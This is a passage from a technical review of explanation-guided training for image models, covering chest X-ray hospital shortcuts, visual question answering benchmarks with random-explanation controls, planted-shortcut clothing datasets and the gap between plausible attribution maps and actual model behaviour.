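The concept penalty discourages the network from using an internal direction that represents the circle. It requires labels showing which images contain a circle, but not where the circle is. Masks helped every network but fully corrected none, and whether they were worth the extra work of locating the circle depended on the architecture. Pahde and colleagues also generated masks automatically, by tracing the concept direction back to the pixels. These worked as well as the true masks on VGG16 (73%) but less well on ResNet50 (43%).

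### When the hospital is the shortcut

Unlike a plaster, a hospital's influence on its images may not have a clear outline. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, combined chest X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and trained networks to detect an enlarged heart. In the 5,542 training images, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones from the NIH. They reversed these proportions in the validation and test images. In a second task, detecting pneumonia, they linked the disease in the same way to the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

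For the heart task, the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, because earlier networks trained on these collections had often relied on the patient's shoulder. For pneumonia, the masks were boxes around the affected areas. Viviano and colleagues compared five ways of using them:

- *Masked* training shuffles the pixels outside the mask, and testing uses ordinary images.
- *ActDiff* shows the network both the full image and the shuffled copy and penalises the distance between its internal representations of the two.
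- *Adversarial* training adds a second network that tries to tell those representations apart, while the main network learns to make this impossible.
- *GradMask* penalises the gradient of the difference between the two classes' logits outside the mask.
- The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues does the same with the summed log-probabilities.

They then measured how well each network's strongest input gradients overlapped with the mask, as the area shared by the two divided by the area that either covers. Averages over ten runs were:

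| Method | Hospital: AUC | Hospital: overlap | View: AUC | View: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

With no correlation in the training data, training on labels alone gave AUCs of 0.93 and 0.76. The best method therefore recovered less than a third of the AUC lost to the hospital shortcut, but most of the AUC lost to the view. An AUC of 0.20 means that the model usually ranks a sick patient below a healthy one. GradMask's 0.49 on the second task is thus a large improvement, but still no better than chance.

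The methods with the best AUCs were not the ones whose attribution maps best overlapped the marked regions. On the hospital task, masked training had the best AUC but slightly worse overlap than training on labels alone. On the view task, ActDiff had the best AUC and GradMask had the best overlap. Viviano and colleagues had found that the two measures rose together on artificial images with a planted box, but they found no such relationship on the X-rays.

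The experiment provides limited evidence about explanations for two reasons. A tenth of the training images, about 550 in the hospital task, broke the correlation, so more labels might also have helped, but Viviano and colleagues did not vary the amount of data. They also tuned every method on images with the correlation reversed, and a developer may not have such images. When the training data contained no hospital correlation, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63, though results varied widely between runs.

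### How a map can improve while the model stays wrong

Suppose a hospital leaves two traces in its X-rays: a difference at the shoulder, outside the mask, and a difference in contrast that also affects the heart, inside the mask. In training, heart size contributes 2 to the correct answer, contrast inside the mask contributes 3, and the shoulder contributes 4, so five ninths of the attribution falls inside the mask. For a patient from the other hospital, both traces count against the correct answer, so the total is 2 − 3 − 4 = −5 and the model is wrong. A perfect mask penalty removes the shoulder's contribution, which puts all of the attribution inside the mask. But the contrast there still counts against the correct answer, so the total is 2 − 3 = −1 and the model is still wrong.

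Viviano and colleagues also argue, in general terms, that a mask does not remove confounders inside it and that the cause of poor generalisation may have no particular location in the image.

The opposite case, in which the model improves but its map does not, probably arises because convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position. A filter learned from the heart can also respond to a shoulder, and the map shows this response as misplaced attention. But Masked training never linked the real shoulder to the diagnosis, so the response need not favour either hospital.

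In a much larger study, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether misplaced attribution is at least a sign of error. They trained two networks on NIH images and examined 303,768 decisions by each, at the NIH and at hospitals in Stanford and Hanoi. For each finding that a network reported, they measured how strongly the attribution was concentrated on the chest and used this to separate right reports from wrong ones. For the convolutional network, the AUC was 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's own confidence separated them better at all three sites, with AUCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69.

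Combining confidence with the heatmap measure made error detection worse in Hanoi. At the NIH, among reports with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the combined detector learned to treat concentrated maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed. These networks had no mask supervision, and "on the chest" is a loose standard for a good explanation, but the result is still evidence against judging a model by whether its heatmap looks sensible.

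That habit matters because training can easily change where heatmaps fall. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, used radiologists' boxes for 14 abnormalities in chest X-rays. For each abnormality present, they computed a Grad-CAM heatmap, which weights a network's late feature maps by their effect on the output, and penalised the share of its strongest values outside that abnormality's boxes. In a convolutional network, the share of the heatmap inside the boxes rose from 14% to 63%, but mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks images for each abnormality, rose only from 0.635 to 0.669. In three transformers, the share also rose steeply, while mean average precision changed by between −0.004 and +0.069. Each figure comes from a single run on images from the same collection, so the results don't show whether any shortcut lost influence. Faruqui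 and Dubey caution that the better alignment is not direct evidence about what causes the predictions.

### Shortcuts without an outline

A mask has to label every pixel as relevant or irrelevant, which can be impossible to do correctly when a chest drain is in the image. Doctors insert drains to treat a collapsed lung, so networks trained to detect the condition learn to use the drain as a cue. The tube often lies across the region that a radiologist would mark as diseased. If the whole region is marked as relevant, the network can still use the drain, but masking out the drain may also hide part of the lung's edge. Pahde and colleagues describe a related difficulty in skin images. A network may represent the colours of a lesion and natural variation in skin tone with the same internal features, so even an exact outline of the lesion would not separate them.

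Other shortcuts cover the whole image, such as differences in brightness and contrast between scanners, or in colour between laboratories that stain tissue slides. To imitate such a shortcut, Pahde and colleagues brightened 10% of the training X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. When they brightened all the test images, a ResNet50's accuracy fell from 81% to 42%. They did not try the mask penalty because there was no region to mark. The concept penalty raised the ResNet50's accuracy to 79%, but raised a transformer's only from 25% to 31%.

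Contextual decomposition can get around the problem in special cases. Rieger and colleagues trained a network on digits whose colour revealed the class, then swapped the colours in the test images. They penalised the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape, and left groups of pixels alone. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31%, whereas with the gradient penalty it stayed at 0.2%. The method works only because of this difference between colour and shape, and it did not recover most of the lost accuracy.

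### Masks against methods that use no explanations

Many methods that don't use explanations need to know which images contain a shortcut, but none need to know where in the image it is. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, apply one such method to chest drains. If 75% of training images with a drain show a collapsed lung and 25% of those without a drain do, an ordinary model learns a different starting probability for each group. The method leaves the network unchanged and recalibrates its scores separately for each group, as if collapsed lungs were equally common in both. A score of 0.75 with a drain and a score of 0.25 without one both become 0.5.

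Recalibration raised the AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 on test images where the drain pointed to the wrong answer, but lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 where the drain pointed to the right one, so most of the original performance had come from the drain. On a second collection, recalibration outperformed a method by Saab and colleagues that trains on boxes or outlines of the disease. The test sets had only 100 images each. Recalibration requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, but it doesn't require drawing on the images or retraining the model.

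Simply rebalancing the training data also works well. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* trained models on data where patients' sex predicted fluid around the lungs in all but 5% of cases. Sex is another feature that no mask can outline. Repeating the rare combinations more often during training raised the AUC from 0.46 to 0.84 on test data where the correlation was reversed. For retinal scans, where the shortcut was a filter applied to the whole image, rebalancing raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.90, and adding a penalty that separates the disease from the shortcut inside the network raised it to 0.98. The study did not test masks.

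Even on ordinary test images, human marks have little clear advantage. *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2025) reports an AUC of 88.4% when human annotations guide a transformer's attention and 89.3% when the guidance comes from the model's own training signal. Some evidence favours explanations in general. Delzer and Bender compared Group DRO, which uses group labels to improve performance on the worst group, with two explanation-based methods. The explanation-based methods usually gained more, but neither relies on hand-drawn masks.

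Developers who can tag the images containing a shortcut, and who have some exceptions to it, currently have little reason to start with masks. But rebalancing and recalibration don't work for the skin patches, because every patched lesion is benign. There are no malignant images with patches to repeat when rebalancing, or to use when estimating the risk of cancer among patched lesions for recalibration. A mask can still train the network to ignore the patch. Deleting the patched images came within 0.01 of the AUC achieved with masks, but this was practical only because more than 9,000 benign images remained. If the disease is rare, or nearly every image of one class contains the artefact, deletion could leave too few images to learn from.

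## Visual question answering: random explanations as a control

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a question about it, such as "What color are the bananas?", and usually picks from a fixed list of a thousand or more answers. The model can take a shortcut by relying on the wording of the question. Most photographed bananas are yellow, so "yellow" is a good guess even without the picture. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) describes models that mostly answered "2" to questions beginning "how many" and "white" to those beginning "what color is". On VQA v2, a standard dataset, a model without access to the images got 43% right, while the best model tested got 60% with them. Guessing worked this well even though the dataset's makers had paired each question with two similar images that have different answers.

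Newer models still have the bias. *HumanVQA* (2026) withheld the images from a range of models, which still answered 49–60% of the questions correctly, compared with 57–94% when they had the images. Some of the correct answers without images were luck, since the models chose from listed options. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested eleven open models on images that contradict expectations, and they often gave the expected answer. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), all eleven models tested did worse on questions worded to reveal as little of the answer as possible.

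### A test set with different answer frequencies

Agrawal and colleagues built the benchmark VQA-CP ("changing priors") to expose this shortcut. They grouped existing questions by their opening words and their answer, then put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. For example, "what color" questions with the answer "white" may appear only in training and those with the answer "black" only in testing. About 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in training, so the test requires few new concepts. The second version has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. The best model's accuracy fell from 60% to 36% on this version, and that of the model without images fell from 43% to 16%.

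More training data built this way would never include the missing combinations. Yes/no questions are almost completely ambiguous. If the "yes" answers to questions beginning "is the person" are in the test set, nearly all such questions in training have the answer "no", and a model can fit them without using the image. Questions about colour are less ambiguous, because a model still has to use the image to tell white objects from red ones.

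### Two methods that use human attention

Both methods start from the UpDn network. An object detector finds up to 36 regions in the image and represents each as a list of numbers. The network weights the regions by their relevance to the question (its *attention*), combines their weighted average with an encoding of the question, and scores each possible answer.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used maps from an earlier project in which people saw a blurred image and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. The maps cover about 6% of the data. A region's human score is E_in/(E_in + E_out), where E_in is the map's average value inside the region and E_out its average outside. The network's score for the region, α, is the gradient of the correct answer's score, summed over the region's features. The two kinds of score have different scales, so HINT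 compares only their order:

loss = Σ |αᵣ − αₛ| + λ · prediction loss

The sum runs over all pairs of regions r and s that the network and the human map rank in opposite orders. Suppose the human map ranks the bananas first, a hand second and the fruit stand third, while the network scores them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. All three pairs are in the wrong order, so the first term is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8.

Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.5% to 46.7%. Training the network's attention to match the human maps, which seems more direct, left accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that later layers need not use what the attention step selects. They hid regions one at a time and compared the effect on the answer with each region's attention and gradient scores. The rank correlation was 0.10 for attention and 0.48 for gradients, so attention was a much less faithful explanation.

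Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a wrong answer can also rely on the right region. Asked what a man is eating, their baseline network focused on the banana but answered "hot dog", the more common answer in training. Their method first builds a set I of six regions that probably matter, using attention maps or the nouns in people's written explanations. With S(a, i) for the gradient of answer a's score on region i and y for the correct answer, it then adds two terms to the prediction loss:

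- The influence term is the minimum, over regions i in I, of Σⱼ max(S(y, j) − S(y, i), 0), where j runs over the regions outside I. It is zero when at least one region in the set matters as much to the correct answer as every region outside it.
- The critical term is Σₐ w(a) · [S(a, v) − S(y, v)], where v is the region that achieves this minimum and a runs over at most five wrong answers that the network scores above the correct one. The weight w(a) is small for near-synonyms such as "cow" and "cattle".

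Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 49.5% with written explanations and to 49.2% with attention maps. There were also fewer questions on which a wrong answer relied on the key region more than the correct answer did (19.6%, down from 35.5%), though part of this drop reflects fewer wrong answers.

Two of Wu and Mooney's results should have raised doubts. Building the region set from nouns in the question and answer, without human explanations, gave 48.5% accuracy. Nearly all of the gain also came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.7% to 72.4%. It fell by one point on counting questions and rose by only two on the remaining "other" questions.

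### Random maps work as well

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, reran both methods with the human scores replaced. In one version they inverted the scores, so that the network learned to rely on the regions people had considered irrelevant. In a second they drew a random score for each region and kept it throughout training, and in a third they drew new random scores on every pass through the data. The table shows average percentage accuracy on VQA-CP over five runs.

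| Region scores | HINT, test | Self-critical, test | HINT, training | Self-critical, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

The human scores made no measurable difference to overall test accuracy. The versions of each method differed by at most 0.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The versions also tended to get the same questions right. HINT with human scores agreed with the other HINT versions (both right or both wrong) on 90–92% of questions, but with plain UpDn on only 84%. The versions with inverted or random scores agreed with one another more often, on 94–97%, so the human maps did have some effect on which questions the network got right.

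They also changed which image regions the network relied on. Among HINT's correct answers, 30% relied most on one of the three regions that people had ranked highest, a larger share than with inverted or random scores. This gain in plausibility did not improve accuracy.

### What the gains came from

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to *regularisation*, which is anything in training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. "No" is a more common answer than "yes" in the VQA-CP training set but less common in the test set. Any disturbance that weakens the learned preference for "no" therefore raises test accuracy, whether or not the model uses the image. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with HINT's human scores and to 66.9% with fixed random scores.

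As further evidence, they cite the drop in training accuracy and a drop from 64.4% to 61.3% on VQA v2, where answer frequencies do not change between training and test. They argue that a model that had learned to look at the right parts of the image would improve on both training and test data. This argument is weaker than the random-score result because the shortcut works on the training data, so even a method that removed it for the right reason could lose accuracy there.

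To test their account, they replaced the region scores with a second loss that trains the network to give every answer a score of zero:

loss = BCE(p, a) + λ · BCE(p, 0)

Here p is the network's list of answer scores, a is the list of correct scores, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss for this task. The loss above contains no information about the image or the right evidence. The network reached 48.9% when this loss was applied to a fixed 1% of the training examples and 48.2% when it was applied to all of them. This gain is all the more surprising because the loss does not favour any particular answer. For a single answer, it is lowest at p = a/(1 + λ), so at the optimum every score shrinks by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The gain therefore presumably comes from disturbing the network during a short period of extra training.

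The breakdown by question type gives slight evidence that the content of the human explanations mattered. On "other" questions, self-critical reasoning scored 48.0% with human explanations, 46.4% with inverted scores and 45.1% with random ones. The overall figure hid this difference because random scores did better on yes/no questions. But plain UpDn scored 47.2% on "other" questions and the zero-score loss reached 47.8%, so the difference came mainly from inverted and random scores lowering accuracy, rather than from human explanations raising it.

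VQA-CP itself made such gains easy. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020), which all three researchers behind the negative study co-wrote, tested a method that guesses answers at random but favours those that were rare in training. It got 83% of yes/no questions right, more than any published method in the comparison. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so most developers had tuned their methods on the test set, which rewards any setting that reverses the answer frequencies seen in training. The paper recommends reporting results on "other" questions separately and testing the same model on held-out data with the same answer frequencies as the training set.

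### Four objectives that need the right regions

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accept the criticism of earlier methods but show that human marks can help when training uses them differently. Let e be the human marks on the regions, u the unmarked regions, and f(x) the network's probabilities for the answers to input x. Write xₑ for the input with the unmarked regions blanked out and xᵤ for the input with the marked ones blanked out. To blank a region, they replace all its features with −1. The model's own explanation, ẽ, consists of the gradients of an answer's score on each region, scaled to unit length. VisFIS adds four objectives to the prediction loss, each with its own weight:

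- *Sufficiency*: cross-entropy(f(xₑ), y). The network should give the correct answer y from the marked regions alone.
- *Uncertainty*: KL(uniform, f(xᵤ)), where KL measures the difference between two probability distributions. Without the marked regions, the network should consider all answers equally likely.
- *Invariance*: Σ |ẽⱼ| over the unmarked regions j. The network should not be sensitive to them. This is close to the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, with absolute values instead of squares.
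- *Alignment*: the cosine similarity between e and ẽ, which training increases. HINT pursues the same aim through rankings.

The question stays visible in all four objectives, so a network that ignored the image would meet the sufficiency objective as well as it fits the labels. It also would not depend on the unmarked regions. The uncertainty objective penalises such a network because it would still answer "yellow" with the bananas blanked out. However, when Ying and colleagues tested each objective alone, uncertainty added the least accuracy under changed answer frequencies, at 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 for invariance, 4.1 for sufficiency and 4.8 for alignment. All four together added 7.0 points. Dembinsky and colleagues later tested objectives of this kind separately on images with planted shortcuts.

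Ying and colleagues made their own training and test sets, which differed in answer frequencies, and chose settings on data that resembled the training set. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes, GQA has photographs with generated questions, and VQA-HAT uses the human attention maps described above. The table shows UpDn's percentage accuracy when the answer frequencies change.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
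|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Labels, with random regions blanked out | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| Self-critical reasoning | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS, correct marks | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

HINT and self-critical reasoning lost nearly all of their advantage here, while VisFIS improved accuracy only with correct marks. VisFIS also raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points on test data with unchanged frequencies, so its gains on data with changed frequencies did not require a loss there.

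The gain matters most on VQA-HAT, the only one of the three datasets with marks from people who were answering the question, but there VisFIS beat the best method without marks by only 1.9 points. With LXMERT, a stronger pretrained network, the gain on CLEVR-XAI was about one point. More labels might also have produced some of the improvement, because these training sets, unlike VQA-CP, keep a minority of the combinations that dominate the test. When Ying and colleagues varied the amount of GQA data from 5,000 to 600,000 examples, the marks helped most between 10,000 and 300,000.

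Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, offer another reason why the earlier methods failed. A human mark gives a location, but the network receives only what the object detector reported there. In their GQA data, the detector had found everything relevant for only 30% of the training questions, so training often pointed the network to a region whose reported content was wrong. They corrected the detector's output in training and tested on questions for which it had found everything relevant. When answer frequencies differed between training and test, accuracy was 62.5% from labels alone, 64.2% with HINT, 64.3% with self-critical reasoning and 68.8% with VisFIS. On VQA-HAT, the same approach did not consistently help. Correcting the detector also requires a full list of the objects in each image, which developers rarely have.

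### When plausibility predicts accuracy

Selvaraju and colleagues had assumed that matching human attention makes a model more accurate. Across the models that Ying and colleagues trained on CLEVR-XAI, average plausibility barely correlated with accuracy (0.14). VisFIS had the highest accuracy, but its explanations agreed with the human marks less than those of the network trained on labels alone.

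Ying and colleagues then sorted about 4 million individual answers by how faithful their explanations were, which they measured by keeping or removing the regions with the highest attribution. Among answers with the most faithful explanations, those with the most plausible explanations were correct about 90% of the time, and those with the least plausible about 12.5% of the time. Among answers with unfaithful explanations, plausibility was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

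Ying and colleagues note that the relationship is not necessarily causal. Easy questions, for example, might produce both correct answers and tidy explanations.

It is also hard to use in practice, because someone has to establish that an explanation is faithful. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two networks of the same design to answer questions such as how many red squares are left of a blue circle. One had to use the positions, while the other could always succeed by counting every red square. Widely used attribution methods failed to distinguish the two.

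### Designing the control

Shrestha and colleagues' experiment shows why researchers cannot attribute a gain to the content of explanations without a random-explanation control. The control must use the same examples, loss and amount of training, and change only the explanations. Friedrich and colleagues met this standard by testing arbitrary masks on Decoy MNIST, where the correct masks were clearly better.

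It is important that the random control uses the same questions as the human attention maps, because extra training on those questions could help even if the maps were useless. Teney and colleagues observed that the VQA questions with human maps happen to have answer frequencies closer to those of the VQA-CP test set. In a comparison with plain UpDn, any benefit from this would be wrongly attributed to the maps, but a model trained with random scores on the same questions would also benefit.

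The gap between correct and random explanations can also exaggerate the benefit of correct ones, because random ones may do harm. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS scored 10.5 points higher with correct marks than with random ones, but only 4.7 points higher than the best method without marks. Most of the harm came from the sufficiency objective. With fixed random marks, this objective trains the network to give the right answer while the relevant object is hidden, which presumably pushes it back towards guessing from the question. A study therefore needs a strong baseline without explanations as well as the random control.

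Ying and colleagues also randomised one objective at a time while keeping the correct marks for the other three. Accuracy under changed frequencies fell from 43.8% to 36.7% with random marks for sufficiency, to 39.6% for alignment and to 41.9% for uncertainty. With random marks for invariance it was 44.2%, slightly higher than with correct ones. So whatever the invariance objective contributes to VisFIS does not seem to depend on where people put the marks.

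Random controls are harder to interpret when the explanations are written. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) gave language models prompts containing worked examples with explanations, then swapped the explanations between examples. Swaps within the same task had mixed effects, while explanations from a different domain consistently lowered accuracy. An explanation from a similar question may still convey what kind of reasoning the task requires, so a small loss from swapping does not show that the content is irrelevant.

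## Planted patches, backgrounds and tints: does a better-looking explanation mean less bias?

VisFIS combined objectives that change the images the network trains on (sufficiency and uncertainty) with objectives that constrain its attributions (invariance and alignment). Dembinsky and colleagues tested whether an objective that makes a network's explanations look right also changes the evidence the network uses. They trained image classifiers with one objective at a time, on data in which they had planted a shortcut.

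### Clothes pasted on photographs

Each image shows one of ten kinds of clothing, cut out of a small grey picture, resized, rotated and pasted at a random place on a photograph. The network has to name the garment. Each version of the data has one shortcut:

- a coloured square in the upper-left corner (the patch);
- the subject of the photograph, so that shirts might mostly appear on pictures of ships (the background);
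- a colour cast over the whole image, garment included (the tint).

The shortcut matches the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. One test set keeps this correlation, and in another the shortcut is random, so it matches in 10% of cases. A clean version of the data has no shortcut. The rationale is the outline of the garment, which is exact because a program pasted the garment into the image.

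Even when 95% of the 20,000 training images follow the correlation, about 1,000 break it. Dembinsky and colleagues did not vary the amount of data, so more labels might also have reduced the bias.

They trained a ResNet18, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs. When trained on labels alone, the ResNet18 became more accurate on the first test set and less accurate on the second as the correlation grew stronger, most of all for patches and tints. The transformer started out better and had less to gain, but showed the same overall pattern. The results below are for the ResNet18.

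### What each objective can remove

Sufficiency adds a copy of each training image with everything outside the garment replaced by the average colour. In the two-feature example, the copy of (1, 3) is (1, 0), so its margin is w₁. The smallest weights that give both images a margin of at least 1 are (1, 0). By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, training therefore turns the weights towards this direction, which ignores the background.

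Training never lowers w₂. Both weights grow at first, then w₂ almost stops growing because the original image already has a large margin, while the copy keeps raising w₁. If the two images count equally, the shape outweighs the shortcut once w₁ passes about 3.5, so the network gets an image with a flipped background right long before the shortcut's share becomes negligible.

A tint also colors the garment's own pixels, so the copy still contains the shortcut. If a third of the tint's strength remains, the copy is (1, 1), and the smallest weights that give both images a margin of at least 1 become (0.5, 0.5). Flipping the tint on the full image then gives a margin of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the network still misclassifies it.

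The Uncertainty method covers the garment and trains the network to assign equal probability to all classes. This should discourage the network from relying on a patch or a tint, but it could meet this target by using the shortcut only when a garment is present. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, tried the same target on photographs with the object removed and found that it worked poorly. Training the network to predict anything except the original class worked better.

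Invariance and alignment use the input gradient as the attribution. On large photographs, *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) found that a network reduced the original gradient penalty by shrinking all its gradients instead of focusing on the object. Dembinsky and colleagues close this loophole by rescaling each map so that its scores add up to one, which means that shrinking every gradient by the same factor leaves the map unchanged.

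A network can also satisfy both objectives while still relying on the background. For example, adding a small shape term to the step-shaped network from the section on digits gives the logit 4·s(x₂) + 0.01·x₁, where x₁ is the shape and x₂ is the background. The step is flat at every training point, so the gradient there is (0.01, 0), and the rescaled map attributes the prediction entirely to the shape. This fully satisfies both objectives, but flipping the background changes the logit from 4.01 to −3.99.

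A tint doesn't even require this trick. An explanation map scores positions, and the tint covers the same positions as the garment, so a network that read only the colour of the garment's pixels would have a perfect map.

Chang and colleagues suggest randomly recolouring the training images when colour is the shortcut. Someone must first know that colour is the problem, and the object's outline then adds little.

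### Accuracy once the shortcut is random

Changing the images raised accuracy on the test set with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 points on average, while constraining the attributions raised it by at most 1.6. Nearly all of the larger gain came from sufficiency, on patches and on backgrounds with a strong correlation. On tints, sufficiency's gains were weaker and less consistent, and the two attribution objectives did comparatively well, although their gains were also small. Uncertainty rarely helped. Many of the gains came with lower accuracy on the test set that keeps the correlation, which is expected when a network stops using a cue that is still predictive there.

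These figures are probably too high. For each objective and dataset, Dembinsky and colleagues trained with five values of λ and reported the one with the best accuracy on the random-shortcut test set. (An appendix describes tuning on validation data, but the main results use the test set to choose λ.) If chance alone makes results vary by a standard deviation of one point, the best of five will be about 1.2 points above their average, even for an objective that does nothing. That could explain much of the 1.6 points but not the 4.8, which further weakens the case for constraining attributions. A developer without shifted test data should expect less from either approach.

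The study also lacks a control with random outlines. In experiments by Ying and colleagues, blanking out random regions produced more than half of the gain from sufficiency. In this study, however, sufficiency produced no noteworthy gain on the clean data, which is evidence against a general benefit from extra images.

Dembinsky and colleagues then tested the networks on each kind of evidence alone. One set of images showed only the garment on a plain background. Another showed only the shortcut, which always matched the class, so a network relying entirely on it could score 100%. When trained with labels alone, the network did better on the patch than on the garment at every strength, even when the patch matched the class in only half of the training images. With backgrounds and tints, it mostly did better on the garment at 50%, had close scores on the two at 80%, and increasingly did better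 on the shortcut at 95%.

Sufficiency shifted this balance towards the garment most reliably, again for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. But part of the shift comes from the test. The garment-only images look just like the copies that sufficiency adds to training, so a network may do better on them simply because it has seen such images. The fall in accuracy on shortcut-only images and the gain on full images with random shortcuts are better evidence. In their own experiments, Ying and colleagues found that accuracy under changed answer frequencies had a correlation of only 0.33 with accuracy on the marked regions alone, compared with 0.86 for ordinary held-out accuracy.

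### Which maps improved

The objectives ranked in the reverse order on plausibility. Invariance and alignment raised the share of attribution inside the garment by up to 14 points on average, while sufficiency had a modest effect and uncertainty had no consistent effect. Because λ was chosen for the best accuracy, the 14 points may well understate how much these objectives can improve an attribution map. Choosing λ for plausibility produced more consistent gains.

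The improvement depended on how one drew the map. Dembinsky and colleagues used six attribution methods. The three based on gradients improved clearly, and the three that hide parts of the image or fit a simpler model to the network's outputs improved less. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, had found much the same on Decoy MNIST. They measured how much of the grey square each method highlighted:

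| Training | Test accuracy | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.9 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 21.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 |

(All figures are percentages. LIME hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the results.) The gradient penalty removed the square completely from the kind of map used in training, but only partly from the others. HINT raised accuracy by almost 18 points but made Grad-CAM highlight more of the square. Someone judging the networks by their Grad-CAM maps would have concluded that HINT had made the bias worse.

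To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues replaced 5% of the pixels at a time with the average colour, once from highest to lowest attribution and once in reverse. If a map is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first run and late in the second. Their score sums the difference between the two runs over all steps and gives early steps far more weight, so a difference at the tenth of 20 steps counts about a sixth as much as one at the first.

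No objective consistently improved this score. Invariance and alignment raised it in some settings, mainly for gradient-based maps, and sufficiency often lowered it. With backgrounds at 95%, sufficiency improved both accuracy and the balance towards the garment, but faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods.

### When the map moves further than the network

The most puzzling case is the patch at 95% with all four objectives combined. Accuracy with random patches rose, the network did better on the garment alone and worse on the patch alone, and its maps moved towards the garment. Faithfulness fell even though the training had worked by all of these measures.

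Dembinsky and colleagues think that training changed the map more than it changed the network. The original network relied on the patch and its map highlighted the patch, so the map was faithful, if implausible. The new network still relies on the patch, though less, while its map highlights mostly the garment.

The measure itself could also produce such a fall. Suppose a network keeps its answer as long as the evidence for it adds up to more than 2. At first the patch supplies 6 and the garment 1. Deleting the patch leaves 1 and changes the answer, while deleting the garment leaves 6 and does not, so a map that ranks the patch highest scores well. After training, the patch supplies 3 and the garment 4. The answer now stays the same if either one is deleted, so no ranking of the two can score well at this stage. The test images for this measure kept the training correlation, so patch and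 garment nearly always supported the same answer. A lower score may therefore partly reflect a network with two usable sources of evidence, which is better than one with a single bad source.

They relate the wider gap between plausibility and behaviour to Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in 1975 after monetary measures had broken down once central banks adopted them as targets. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and here the measure is agreement with a human outline.

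El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The clothing results mostly resemble the weak form. Chang and colleagues ran into the strong one with Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted on photographs of land or water, where 95% of the training backgrounds match the bird. They tested on birds with the wrong background and measured how well each network's attributions picked out the bird's pixels, on a scale up to 100:

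| Training | Map score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 48.8 | 76.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 10 | 55.0 | 77.6 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1000 | 57.7 | 72.4 |
| Background replaced with noise | 50.6 | 80.7 |
| Bird removed and the gap filled in | 48.4 | 85.6 |
| Both image changes and the penalty | 50.2 | 90.6 |

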